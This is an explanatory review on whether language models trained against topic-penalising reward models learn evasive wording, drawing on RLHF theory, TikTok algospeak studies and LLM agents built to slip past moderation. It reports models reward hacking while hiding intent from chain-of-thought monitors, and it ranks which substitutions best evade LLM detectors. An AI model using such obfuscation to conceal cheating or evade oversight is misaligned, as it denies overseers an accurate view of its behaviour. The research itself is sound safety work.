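# Do language models learn evasive vocabulary when trained against reward models that penalise topics?

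## Reward models, word penalties and the ways a policy can respond

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is one stage in turning a raw text predictor into a chatbot. People can't rate every answer the model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score in their place. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

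If a reward model marks an answer down only because it contains a certain word, the language model can avoid the penalty by keeping the answer and changing the word. Users of moderated platforms do something similar when they write in algospeak, coded or altered wording that gets past automated filters. Whether language models learn to do the same depends partly on what reward models penalise and partly on how the penalty changes the model during training.

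### From preferences to a score

Reward models are usually trained on a large set of comparisons. A rater, human or machine, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is normally a language model with a small added part that outputs one number, and it learns to give the picked answer the higher number. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap between two scores matters. Adding ten to every score would not change the preferences the model predicts.

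The comparisons don't record why raters preferred one answer to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a label as a record that one answer won, and the reward model has to infer from many such labels a number that would explain the wins. Suppose raters rejected a few hundred answers that gave reckless advice about drugs, and most of those answers contained the word "overdose". Either the recklessness or the word could explain the rejections. The word is a surface feature, which is a property of an answer's wording or form, such as a particular word, the length or the layout, rather than its meaning. Unless the comparisons also include good answers that contain "overdose", the data can't separate the two explanations, and the reward model may well learn some of each.

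The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. In a common version of the method, the policy generates a batch of answers to one prompt, for example sixteen, and the reward model scores them. An update then makes the answers that scored above the batch average more probable and the rest less probable. This repeats with new prompts for thousands of steps. Features that high-scoring answers share become more frequent, whether or not they make the answers better.

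Unchecked optimisation against a reward model fails in familiar ways. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and fluent mathematics that ends in a wildly wrong answer. The standard safeguard is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest where the policy favours text that the reference policy would hardly ever have written.

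The KL penalty is small when a policy switches to a common synonym, because the reference policy was already fairly likely to use it. The penalty is much larger for a made-up word, which the reference policy was extremely unlikely to use. But the penalty depends on probabilities, not meaning, so if the reference policy was equally likely to write an evasive sentence or a frank one, moving to the evasive one is penalised no more than moving to the frank one.

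### How a reward comes to punish a topic

A topic-sensitive reward model gives a lower score when a topic or its usual words come up, whether or not the answer is bad. Suppose a user asks whether to take paracetamol tablets on top of a cold remedy that already contains paracetamol. A good answer has to say that the two doses add up and that the total can be an overdose. A reward model that penalises the word "overdose" would lower the score of any answer that uses it, including a good one.

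The crudest way to penalise a topic is to list forbidden strings. A few lines of code can then search each answer and deduct points for any match. Researchers train models with checks of this kind. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) works with instructions such as leaving the word "ride" out of a story. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) uses a list of forbidden names, aliases and descriptions as a reward for unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing what it knows about a person or subject. These checks only match strings, so a list that includes "overdose" penalises the word on a medicine label as well as in a suicide method.

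A developer can instead use a monitor, such as a classifier, a probe of the model's internal activity, or a judging model that flags unwanted content, and feed its verdict directly into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that OpenAI built into GPT-5. It multiplies two grades between 0 and 1, one for how well the answer follows a written safety policy and one for how helpful it is, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The safety grader assesses the whole answer against the policy, which should make it less oversensitive than a word list. But if such a grader were slightly oversensitive about drugs and gave the paracetamol answer 0.5 for safety, an equally helpful answer in blander words that scored 1 for safety would get twice the reward.

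A reward model can also become topic-sensitive without anyone intending it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten openly available reward models and found that references to certain groups, including Jews and Black people, scored systematically low. They suggest harmlessness training as a possible cause. Raters reject hateful answers, and those answers name the groups they target, so a reward model could learn to give the names themselves low scores.

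A penalty on the word "overdose" may be realistic. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, includes it with "kill", "bleed" and "suicide" among the trigger words used to build safe questions that a model might wrongly refuse. *XSTest* (2023) attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting". Lambert recalls that chatbots in 2023 would not explain how to kill a Linux process, but also blames deployment settings, such as operators' standing instructions to the models.

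Some of that sensitivity persists in newer models. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models, whereas replacing an inert word changed them by at most 2 points. The replaced words were in users' prompts, so the result bears on reward models only by analogy. Outright refusal of medical questions is also now rare. *HealMed* (2026) measured a rate of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 on open-ended questions in nine languages. A real user with a cold would almost certainly get an answer, so the paracetamol case is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

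### What the policy can do about it

Under the penalty on "overdose", training could take the answer in quite different directions.

| Response | What the paracetamol answer turns into |
|---|---|
| Fix what was wrong | No change, since the warning was correct |
| Drop the topic or refuse | "Please ask a pharmacist." |
| Use an ordinary synonym | "Together they can add up to a toxic dose." |
| Use a roundabout phrase | "Together they can come to more than your liver can cope with." |
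| Coin a word | "Together they can add up to an overd0se." |
| Keep the behaviour and stop mentioning it | "Leave the tablets out while you are on the cold remedy," with no reason |

A designer hopes the policy will respond by fixing the fault in its answer, which is possible only when the answer has one. When somebody asks for the exact current and wiring to set off a pyrotechnic charge, a model can leave out the figures and discuss licensed suppliers and safety standards instead. Yuan and colleagues designed their reward to encourage this kind of change in content. Their helpfulness grade also gives credit for a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives, so a policy that expects a low safety grade for answering directly can refuse in this way and still get credit for helpfulness. In the paracetamol case, such a refusal sends the user to a pharmacist without giving them the warning.

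A policy that drops the substance of an answer can go much further than a polite refusal. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for meeting constraints that code can check, such as using given keywords. In one example, the prompt asked for the most profitable price for a flower shop's pots and required certain words. The model wrote those words repeatedly in bold and never addressed the pricing problem. That reward required words, whereas a topic penalty forbids them, but a policy can satisfy either check without answering the question.

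Researchers who penalise words already plan for synonyms and roundabout phrases. The unlearning study's rubric counts it as bad style to answer the original question with the names removed, or to use "abstract substitutes for the same protected facts". Players of the party game Taboo need much the same skill. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had language models play it by describing a target in at most 30 words, without using the words on a forbidden list or any others from the same root. Those models were explicitly told to avoid the words, whereas a model trained with a topic-sensitive reward has only the scores to learn from.

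The outcome in the last row of the table looks harmless for cold remedies, but much less so where the behaviour itself is the problem. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes experiments in which a small model could pass a rigged puzzle only by cheating, for instance by looking up the stored solution. Penalising the phrase "ground truth" in the model's output almost eliminated the phrase, even from the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its answer), which the penalty did not cover. The model still looked up the solution. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, similarly reports that agents under heavy pressure from a monitor of their reasoning hid their intent and kept cheating at a significant rate.

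The policy can reach any of these outcomes without planning to. If three answers out of sixteen happen to say "toxic dose" and are otherwise as good as the rest, those three score higher and the next update makes their wording more likely. This can only happen if the policy already writes the alternative sometimes, which is another reason to expect ordinary synonyms before coinages.

### When new wording counts as evasive vocabulary

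Evasive vocabulary is wording that keeps a penalised meaning but avoids the penalised form, and that becomes more common because it avoids the penalty. To identify it, a researcher has to show that the meaning persists, that the penalised form becomes rarer, and that the penalty caused the change.

"Toxic dose", the roundabout phrase and the misspelling all meet the criteria for meaning and form. Whether they meet the criterion for cause depends on what the policy would have written without the penalty. "Please ask a pharmacist" fails on meaning because it omits the warning. A real repair also fails on meaning, because it removes objectionable content that nobody wants back. Silent continuation, a related problem, is harder to classify. The policy continues the conduct but stops mentioning it. A search for new vocabulary would miss this because there is no substitute word to find.

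The test of cause matters most, because vocabulary changes during training anyway. Lexical drift is any change in a model's word use during training, whether or not it avoids a penalty. *Magistral* (2025) reports that training the Magistral reasoning model on mathematics and code with no constraint on language frequently produced outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, even though English words carried no penalty. (Adding 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found the same language throughout stopped the mixing.) Lambert counts stock openings such as "Certainly!" among the signs of too much optimisation in early chatbots, and these are drift as well. So a fall in "overdose" and a rise in "toxic dose" are weak evidence that the penalty caused the change until someone trains the same model on the same data without the penalty and compares the two.

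How a policy responds to a penalty also depends on how much the answer needs the penalised word. If a short history of paracetamol closes by remarking that overdoses are dangerous, the policy can delete the remark without failing the task. The answer about the cold remedy, however, fails if it omits that the combined dose may be harmful. An answer nearly always needs the information rather than the particular word, so the policy can use a synonym instead. Evasive vocabulary should therefore appear in answers like this one, if it appears anywhere. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar distinction for written reasoning, between tasks that a model can't do without thinking out loud and tasks where it merely tends to.

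All of this assumes that some part of the reward measures the failure, and often no part does. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five model configurations on rewards that checked only whether an answer met its formal constraints. The average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality of the answers, which another model judged on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. With a reward like that, a policy can leave out information the answer needs without losing any reward, so it doesn't need to find another way to express it.

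### What each kind of evidence can settle

Studies of people on moderated platforms can show that penalising words leads to substitutes, and what those substitutes look like. But people know about the filter and learn workarounds from one another, and a policy may do neither. Optimisation theory can predict which outputs should become more likely under a given penalty if training reaches its optimum, but real runs may never reach it.

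Audits of reward models score a fixed set of answers and check which words lower the score. They can establish that an incentive to avoid a word exists, but not that any policy has responded to it. Training experiments provide the best evidence on cause because they can compare a run with the penalty to one without it, although small models and toy tasks make it hard to know how far the results generalise. Released models have realistic scale and real users, but outsiders rarely have access to a version trained the same way without the penalty. Without that comparison, a word that disappears between two versions of a chatbot may have done so for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

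## How people rename topics when platforms penalise words

TikTok, the short-video app, runs automated checks on every video and sends possible breaches of its rules to human moderators. It may take a video down, or leave it up but stop recommending it, which users call shadow-banning. Creators who think a word triggered this often post again with a substitute, known as algospeak. Klug, Steen and Yurechko studied the practice in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023). In June 2022 they gathered 70 examples from news articles and social media posts and searched TikTok for videos that used them. They wrote to 198 of the creators they found and interviewed 19.

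### What the substitutes look like

The 70 examples fall into roughly six groups.

| How people form the substitute | Examples |
|---|---|
| Respell the word with numbers or symbols | "k1ll", "auti$m", "depressi0n" |
| Use a sound-alike | "seggs" for sex, "ouid" for weed, "not see" for Nazi |
| Abbreviate | "SA" for sexual assault |
| Give an existing word a new meaning | "accountant" for sex worker, "swimmers" for vaccinated people |
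| Use an emoji | a corn cob for porn, a snowflake for cocaine |
| Make up a word or compound | "unalive" for kill or suicide, "leg booty community" for LGBT community |

Some examples fit more than one row. "Le dollar bean", for "lesbian", is the respelling "le$bean" read aloud.

The groups differ in how easily readers and filters can recognise them. Most readers understand "k1ll" immediately, but a filter can also catch it if its makers have listed the usual swaps of numbers for letters. TikTok can't block "accountant" without blocking real accountants, but a viewer who doesn't know the code will think the video is about bookkeeping. "Unalive" is a useful compromise because it looks nothing like "suicide" but its parts explain its meaning.

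The creators thought new words worked better than respellings. One, who makes social commentary, said TikTok could detect "s3x", so people now had to say "seggs". The same creator thought algospeak worked about 90 percent of the time. Another found that "unalive" worked better than breaking up the original word with punctuation. These are impressions, because creators rarely learn why a video got past moderation.

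Several creators did more than change spellings. A sex educator told viewers to put "rubber bands" on their "eggplant" when they meant condoms. Another creator whispered words like "vulva" in case the app was scanning the audio. Some people in revealing clothes captioned their videos "fake body" because they believed the filter would then not count bare skin as nudity. A search for missing words would not find this last tactic, because it adds a phrase without replacing any words.

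Most of the 19 creators interviewed didn't think the material they were disguising broke the rules. They made videos about sex education, LGBTQ life, books, pole dancing and comedy. One wrote out the word "harassment" in an educational video about sexual assault, and TikTok took the video down for harassment or bullying. The creator found that such videos stayed up if the word was partly masked. The interviewees also called the moderation random, inconsistent and biased against marginalised groups. Their complaint that it ignored context matters most here, because a topic-sensitive reward model has the same fault.

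### Avoiding words on the strength of a rumour

People often don't know whether a word carries a penalty. The creators had worked out the rules by watching what happened to their posts, reading the published guidelines and copying one another. One believed that TikTok kept a secret list of unapproved words, but admitted that this was speculation. Another talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised to see others using code for it.

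Platforms say they keep their moderation rules secret because people would otherwise evade them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that this leaves creators guessing which rules their work must follow. Researchers call these guesses folk theories, and creators use them to decide which words to replace with algospeak, the substitute vocabulary meant to avoid moderation.

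A survey suggests that such theories match experience only loosely. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, questioned 627 people in the UK who had posted on the app. Only 12.8% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% said it had suppressed something. About half of those who reported suppression had never had a post removed. Suppression is hard to confirm from outside the platform because the usual sign is that few people watched.

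Respondents believed that censorship went further than that. On average, they thought that TikTok's algorithm censored swearing, political content and non-erotic posts about sex, though they doubted that the published guidelines forbade any of these. Nonbinary respondents, of whom there were only 24, agreed more strongly than men that it censored posts about social justice, but none of them reported losing such a post. Ungless and colleagues suggest that people base these beliefs on what they do and don't see in their feeds, on other users' stories and on how they are treated offline. Some removals were not mistakes. Half of the men who reported one said the post included content that some people might find offensive.

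The survey had no question about which words people avoided, and its repeated use of "censorship" may have influenced the answers. It supports the claim that people believe in penalties they haven't experienced. In the interviews, one creator described using algospeak to "play it safe" in videos that broke no rule. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who studies the same habit, calls it "linguistic self-censorship" in an interview with the University of Illinois.

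The words also spread to places with no filter. A student columnist in The DePaulia, DePaul University's newspaper, admitted in 2026 to using algospeak without noticing. The popularity of a coded word is therefore a poor guide to what a platform penalises, because some people use it to avoid a real penalty, some to avoid an imagined one, and some because their friends do.

### What happened after Instagram restricted its tags

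The record from Instagram is earlier and much larger. After a newspaper exposé of posts that encouraged eating disorders, the company stopped returning search results for hashtags such as #proana, short for "pro-anorexia". Users added a letter and kept posting under #proanaa, as Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) recounts.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what happened to pro-eating-disorder communities after Instagram banned searches on several of their tags and attached warnings to others. The title is one of the variants they found. It changes a vowel and doubles a consonant in "thigh gap", so it is further from the original spelling than #proanaa is from #proana.

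Users included the original tag and several variants in the same post. Chancellor told The Daily Dot that they did this to show other people what the new tag meant. This also let the researchers match variants to originals by looking at which tags appeared together.

Posts with the variants drew more likes and comments, on average, than posts with the original spellings. The posts with variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's own account of the work, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

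The evidence is weaker for that account's headline claim, that banning words made the problem worse. People who learn a new tag are probably a community's most committed members, and their posts may have been more severe before the ban. A post with many tags also turns up in more searches, which could raise its likes even if the audience is no more enthusiastic. The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that restricting the tags didn't stop the communities from finding one another.

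The researchers proposed leaving the terms searchable and putting links to help organisations on the page users reach. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box, and neither measure gives users a reason to respell words.

Ten years later, the substitutes are harder to list. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, argue that banning each variant pushes users towards innocent tags that a platform can't reasonably ban. For example, "#3D" means "ED" (eating disorder) inside the community and three-dimensional modelling elsewhere. They describe a video that combines an empty bowl, a slow song about wanting a perfect body, the word "breakfast" and that tag. The parts are harmless individually and convey the message only in combination. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it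 isn't clear how much of the content now works this way.

### The euphemism treadmill, with and without a filter

People replaced taboo words long before platforms existed. "Toilet" once meant a cloth, then washing and dressing, before English speakers used it to avoid a blunter word. "Moron" began as a clinical term for a mild intellectual disability and became an insult. A replacement comes to cause the same discomfort as the old word because it names the same thing, so speakers look for another. The psychologist Steven Pinker called this the euphemism treadmill.

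Algospeak also stops working over time. When the interviewers searched TikTok for their 70 terms, "ouid", "sewer slide" and "kermit sewer slide" (the last two stand for suicide) returned no videos, only reminders of the app's rules or a crisis line number. "The platform learns," Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, and people then move on to new codes, images or gestures.

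A euphemism stops working when listeners start to hear the old word in it, however, while algospeak stops working when a company updates its filter, even though people may still find the term acceptable. How quickly people replace algospeak therefore depends on how often the company updates its filter. If the filter never changes, as with a reward model that stays fixed during training, the first substitute that works can keep working.

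### How far a word can change before readers lose it

A coded word has to get past the filter and still make sense to its audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, treat this as a measurable trade-off. They use the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and bystanders who overhear. In algospeak, the bystander is a moderation system, and the speaker wants everyone else to understand.

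Let *d* stand for how heavily somebody has altered a text, for example the number of words replaced. *U*(*d*) is the share of readers who still recover the meaning, and *D*(*d*) is the probability that a detector flags the text. Both should fall as *d* rises. The researchers model the readers' side as an S-shaped curve:

*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(*d* − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers can no longer follow the text, and α sets how abruptly readers stop following it. A community with plenty of shared slang has a larger β, because its members can follow heavier alteration. The majority understandable modulation (MUM) is the amount of alteration beyond which fewer than half the readers can follow a text, averaged over many texts.

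A writer who wants to reach people without being caught does best with the level of disguise *d* that maximises *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)), where *U*(*d*) is the share of readers who understand the post and *D*(*d*) is the chance that the detector catches it. If three-quarters of readers understand a version and the detector catches 40% of such posts, the score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. A heavier disguise that the detector never catches, but that only a third of readers understand, scores 0.33, so it is worse.

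To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that most strongly marked it as misinformation. One of the researchers then altered the sentences at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, using seven kinds of substitution, which produced 700 items. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, judged whether each item contained misinformation. The same models, rather than human readers, also had to restore the original words with at least 95% similarity.

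For GPT-4o-mini, the model that Fillies and colleagues analyse in most detail, the fitted curves cross the halfway mark at these points:

| Kind of substitution | Replaced words at which detection falls to half | Replaced words at which restoration falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling into a non-word | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| Sound-alike spelling | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| Respelling into another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
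| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

(A second table in the paper puts the detection figure for code words at 3.7.)

Taken at face value, the table suggests that code words are a poor way to evade detection. After a single replacement, the reader loses the meaning while the detector still catches most items. Emoji and paraphrases give similar results. Only respelling a word as another word defeats the detector before the reader loses the meaning, and only by a small margin.

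But people do use code words and emoji successfully, so the test must be leaving something out, partly the effect of practice. A TikTok user who sees "accountant" for the tenth time has no trouble understanding it, whereas the models had no practice with the code words and restored a single one correctly only 40% of the time. The scoring is also strict, because a reader can understand a paraphrase without guessing the exact word it replaced.

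When a model finds no misinformation in a heavily altered sentence, the changes may have removed the claim rather than disguised it, which makes the detection figures hard to interpret. One original sentence is the claim that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen and kills you. In its most altered version, emoji replace five words, and "oxygen" has become an ice cream.

The ranking of the strategies is more believable than the exact thresholds. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 model-strategy pairings, and restoration fell significantly in 33. Misspellings such as "Kovit" barely reduced detection by most models, while code words halved it after roughly two to four replacements, depending on the model. The TikTok creators had reached the same conclusion by trial and error. When a language model does the monitoring, odd spellings therefore hide a topic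 poorly, and ordinary words used in unusual roles are the substitutes most likely to escape detection.

### Language models in the users' place

Two simulations used language models as the moderated users. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) had agents built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 share forbidden information with one another. A supervisor ran a keyword filter over each message, then used GPT-3.5 to judge the messages that passed. When it found a violation, it sent the agents the offending text and the reason it broke the rule. The agents used this record to write themselves new instructions and tried again. Their weights never changed, so everything they learned was stored in the record and the instructions.

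In the simplest of three scenarios, two agents each held a number between 1 and 100 and had to convey it without talking about numbers. An agent with the number 58 described a seesaw balanced in mid-air. GPT-4 evaded the supervisor as well in round 7 as GPT-3.5 did in round 17. In a second scenario, a buyer had to arrange an illegal pet sale. One buyer described a parrot as a colourful "canvas" that produced melodious tunes. GPT-4 evaded the supervisor reliably after about 10 rounds, and GPT-3.5 after about 25.

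The third scenario was closer to a real forum. Four agents argued about releasing treated nuclear wastewater into the sea, and the supervisor deleted any post that broke its rules. The agents needed ten surviving posts. In the first round, GPT-3.5 took 102 attempts and GPT-4 took 27. After ten rounds of practice, they averaged 26.68 and 11.68 attempts. GPT-4 had turned to metaphors about subjects such as navigation. GPT-3.5 had mostly stopped mentioning the water, and both models often failed to get their opinions across.

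The follow-up study, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used four newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V2 and Qwen-Turbo. GPT-4o-mini was always the supervisor. Each agent kept a pool of up to 20 written strategies, some for avoiding detection and some for being understood. A genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines successful strategies, selected which ones to use next. The agents passed on four-digit passwords in one game and played a new version of the pet sale in another. The researchers ran every condition 15 times, for 50 rounds of up to five turns each.

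The researchers counted the turns that agents completed before the supervisor stepped in, and measured how much of the information got through. A round that the supervisor cut short scored zero for accuracy, so an agent could do well only by getting the information across without being caught. Both measures rose unevenly over the rounds. GPT-4o lasted longest, with 136.2 turns in the pet sale and 84.2 in the password game, while Qwen-Turbo lasted about 50 in each. Fifty uninterrupted rounds would have totalled 250 turns, so even the best model was usually caught partway through a conversation.

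A varied vocabulary didn't help much by itself. In the password game, Qwen-Turbo had the highest proportion of distinct words of the four models but the fewest turns. This result is relevant to anyone who hopes to spot evasion by watching for richer or stranger vocabulary.

Forty human reviewers then read a sample of GPT-4o's successful conversations. Their average ratings were 3.4 or higher out of 5 on most measures, including how easily they understood the hidden meaning. They were less convinced by parts of the pet sale, where phrases such as "tropical chatterbird" for a parrot and "Rising Sun coins" for Japanese yen could seem forced.

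The agents in both simulations had explicit instructions, like the models that played Taboo, so the results show what models can do on request, but not what they would gradually start doing under a reward. The feedback was also far more detailed than a reward score, since it identified the offending text and included a reason.

The models relied on analogy and roundabout description. Cai and colleagues note that the models rarely coined code words in the 2025 runs. They attribute this partly to RLHF, which favours mainstream prose, and partly to a shortage of subcultural slang in the training data. If that is right, a model under pressure to avoid a word is more likely to write "a creature with bright plumage" than to coin a word like "unalive".

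### Topics that vanish without a substitute

The interviewers found their 19 creators by searching for algospeak, so all of them had kept talking about the difficult subject. The search would have missed someone who stopped posting about abortion after losing a video. The Instagram data have a similar gap. Flow reports that by 2018, users who posted about eating disorders were leaving out hashtags and other textual clues. A count of tags would show this as a decline in the topic, even though the images were still there.

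Lists of algospeak also over-represent conspicuous words. A researcher looking for nonstandard words will notice "unalive" but not a creator who says "passed away" where they would once have said "killed". A language model would be expected to use ordinary synonyms first, so there is least evidence from humans where a comparison would be most useful.

It is easier to show that a penalty caused an odd spelling than a softer synonym. For odd spellings, the evidence is strong even without a control group. "Thyghgapp", for example, appeared after Instagram restricted the tag it imitates, and it is hard to think of another reason for anyone to type it. A softer synonym could reflect tact, fashion or a change of audience as easily as fear of a filter.

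Ungless and colleagues suggest testing platforms directly, as earlier researchers did by posting material to Chinese websites to see what the censors removed. Such a test would show which words TikTok suppresses. A researcher could find out what users would have written without the filter only if the company switched it off for some of them.

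## What optimisation theory predicts

For a language model, outsiders can calculate part of the comparison they can't make on TikTok. Given the reward, the reference policy and the strength of the KL penalty, a short formula gives the exact mix of answers that would maximise the training objective, and anyone can work out that mix with and without a penalty on a particular word. Real training only approximates this result and tends to deviate from it in a predictable direction.

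### The policy that training aims for

The best compromise between a high average reward and a small KL penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The prompt is x, and y is a complete answer to it. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives that answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Because of the exponential function, exp, each extra β of reward makes an answer's weight about 2.7 times larger. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, Z, gives π*(y|x), the optimal policy's probability for the answer.

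Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence, so an answer that starts out improbable needs a high reward to become common.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof short enough to repeat. For any policy π,

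average reward − β·KL(π, π_ref) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π, π*)

Training is meant to maximise the left side. KL(a, b) measures how far policy a is from policy b. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. β·ln Z is the same for every policy, so the right side is largest only when π equals π*. Dymetman traces the result to control theory in the mid-2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

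A penalty's size matters only relative to β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number.

### Penalising one word, then its substitutes

Let *d* now be the penalty for using a particular wording. The formula multiplies the weight of every answer that uses that wording by exp(−*d*/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged. The other answers gain the probability that these lose, in proportion to how likely each already was.

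Suppose the policy can word the earlier paracetamol warning in four ways that are equally good apart from the penalty. With *d* = 2 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(−4), or about 0.018.

| Wording | Reference policy | Penalty on the plain word | Penalty on the plain word and the synonym | Penalty on all but the coined word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word ("overdose") | 70% | 4% | 11% | 70% |
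| Synonym ("toxic dose") | 20% | 64% | 3% | 20% |
| Roundabout phrase | 9.99% | 32% | 86% | 10% |
| Coined word | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.5% |

When only the plain word carries a penalty, each of the other wordings becomes about 3.2 times as common, so the synonym is still twice as common as the roundabout phrase. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio whatever the value of β. A smaller β would remove the last few uses of "overdose", but it would not make the coined word more common relative to the synonym.

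Adding the synonym to the list of penalised words lets the plain word recover from 4% to 11%, because both words now carry the same penalty and the plain one was more common to begin with. Penalising all three ordinary wordings brings back roughly the original mix. Nearly every answer now receives the same penalty, so the penalty hardly affects the choice between them. The coined word is about 54 times as common as it was, but it still appears in only about one answer in 180.

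A coined word with reference probability *p* takes over when its weight exceeds the combined weight of the penalised wordings, (1 − *p*)·exp(−*d*/β). Rearranged, it becomes the majority when

*d* > β·ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

For *p* = 0.0001 and β = 0.5, the threshold is about 4.6. The coined word's share rises sharply around it, from 23% at a penalty of 4 to 69% at 5 and 94% at 6. The threshold rises only slowly with rarity, so a word a hundred times rarer would have a threshold of about 6.9.

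Lowering β greatly reduces the reward advantage that a coinage needs. With β = 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' training experiments, the threshold would be about 0.18 on the same reward scale. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for reasoning tasks often uses a very small KL penalty or none. So the optimum alone gives little reason to expect a policy to keep using ordinary words once all of them are penalised.

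These results also depend on the assumption of equal quality. If the roundabout phrase scored 0.5 less than the synonym because it was clumsy, the synonym's share under the first penalty would rise from 64% to 80%, and the phrase's would fall from 32% to 15%. At β = 0.1, the same gap would leave the phrase with about 0.3%.

We can safely treat all the answers that contain "toxic dose" as one option. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models follow hints, includes a proof that rewarding a single yes-or-no feature of an answer changes the odds of that feature by an exact factor. The mix of answers stays the same both among those with the feature and among those without it. A penalty on "overdose" therefore does not make the answers that avoid the word more careful. It can still change other features correlated with the wording. If answers with "toxic dose" tend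 to be longer, for example, average length rises too. Lamparth and colleagues prove theorems about a related problem, in which correcting one bias in a reward shifts the policy onto another.

Korbak and colleagues consider this selectiveness a virtue. Their example is a dialogue system that must never curse. Ideally, every sequence containing a curse has zero probability and all other sequences keep their original relative probabilities, so the model's language doesn't degenerate. But this means that insults without curse words also remain as likely as before, relative to the other remaining sequences.

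### When dropping the topic wins

All four wordings contain the warning. Suppose now that the reference policy leaves it out of 5% of answers, and that the four wordings share the other 95% in the same proportions as before. Leaving it out makes the answer worse and costs *c* in reward, so omission has a weight of 0.05·exp(−*c*/β). With the same penalty and the same β, the optimal policy omits the warning this often:

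| Wordings that carry the penalty | Omission costs nothing | Omission costs 0.5 | Omission costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Plain word | 14% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Plain word and synonym | 31% | 14% | 0.8% |
| All but the coined word | 74% | 51% | 5% |

Even a modest penalty for omission keeps it rare while a good synonym remains unpenalised. Once all the ordinary wordings are penalised, most outputs omit the content if the penalty for omission is below about 0.53. The left-hand column is plausible, since Yoon and colleagues' rewards checked only formal constraints and did not penalise missing content.

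Omission also starts out much more likely than invention. In this example, the reference policy is more than 500 times as likely to leave out the warning as to use the coined word. The coined word therefore overtakes omission only if leaving out the warning lowers the reward by more than about 3.1, which is larger than the penalty for saying "overdose". If a designer keeps adding words to the list, the model will usually omit the content before it invents new vocabulary, unless the reward also strongly favours the content.

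An experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, shows how cheaply a policy can fall silent. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's part and also served as the reference policy. Instead of a fixed KL penalty, the agent had a limit on how far it could move from the reference over a whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is a unit of KL divergence. Ten nats are enough for a policy to do all the time what the reference policy does once in about 22,000 tries.)

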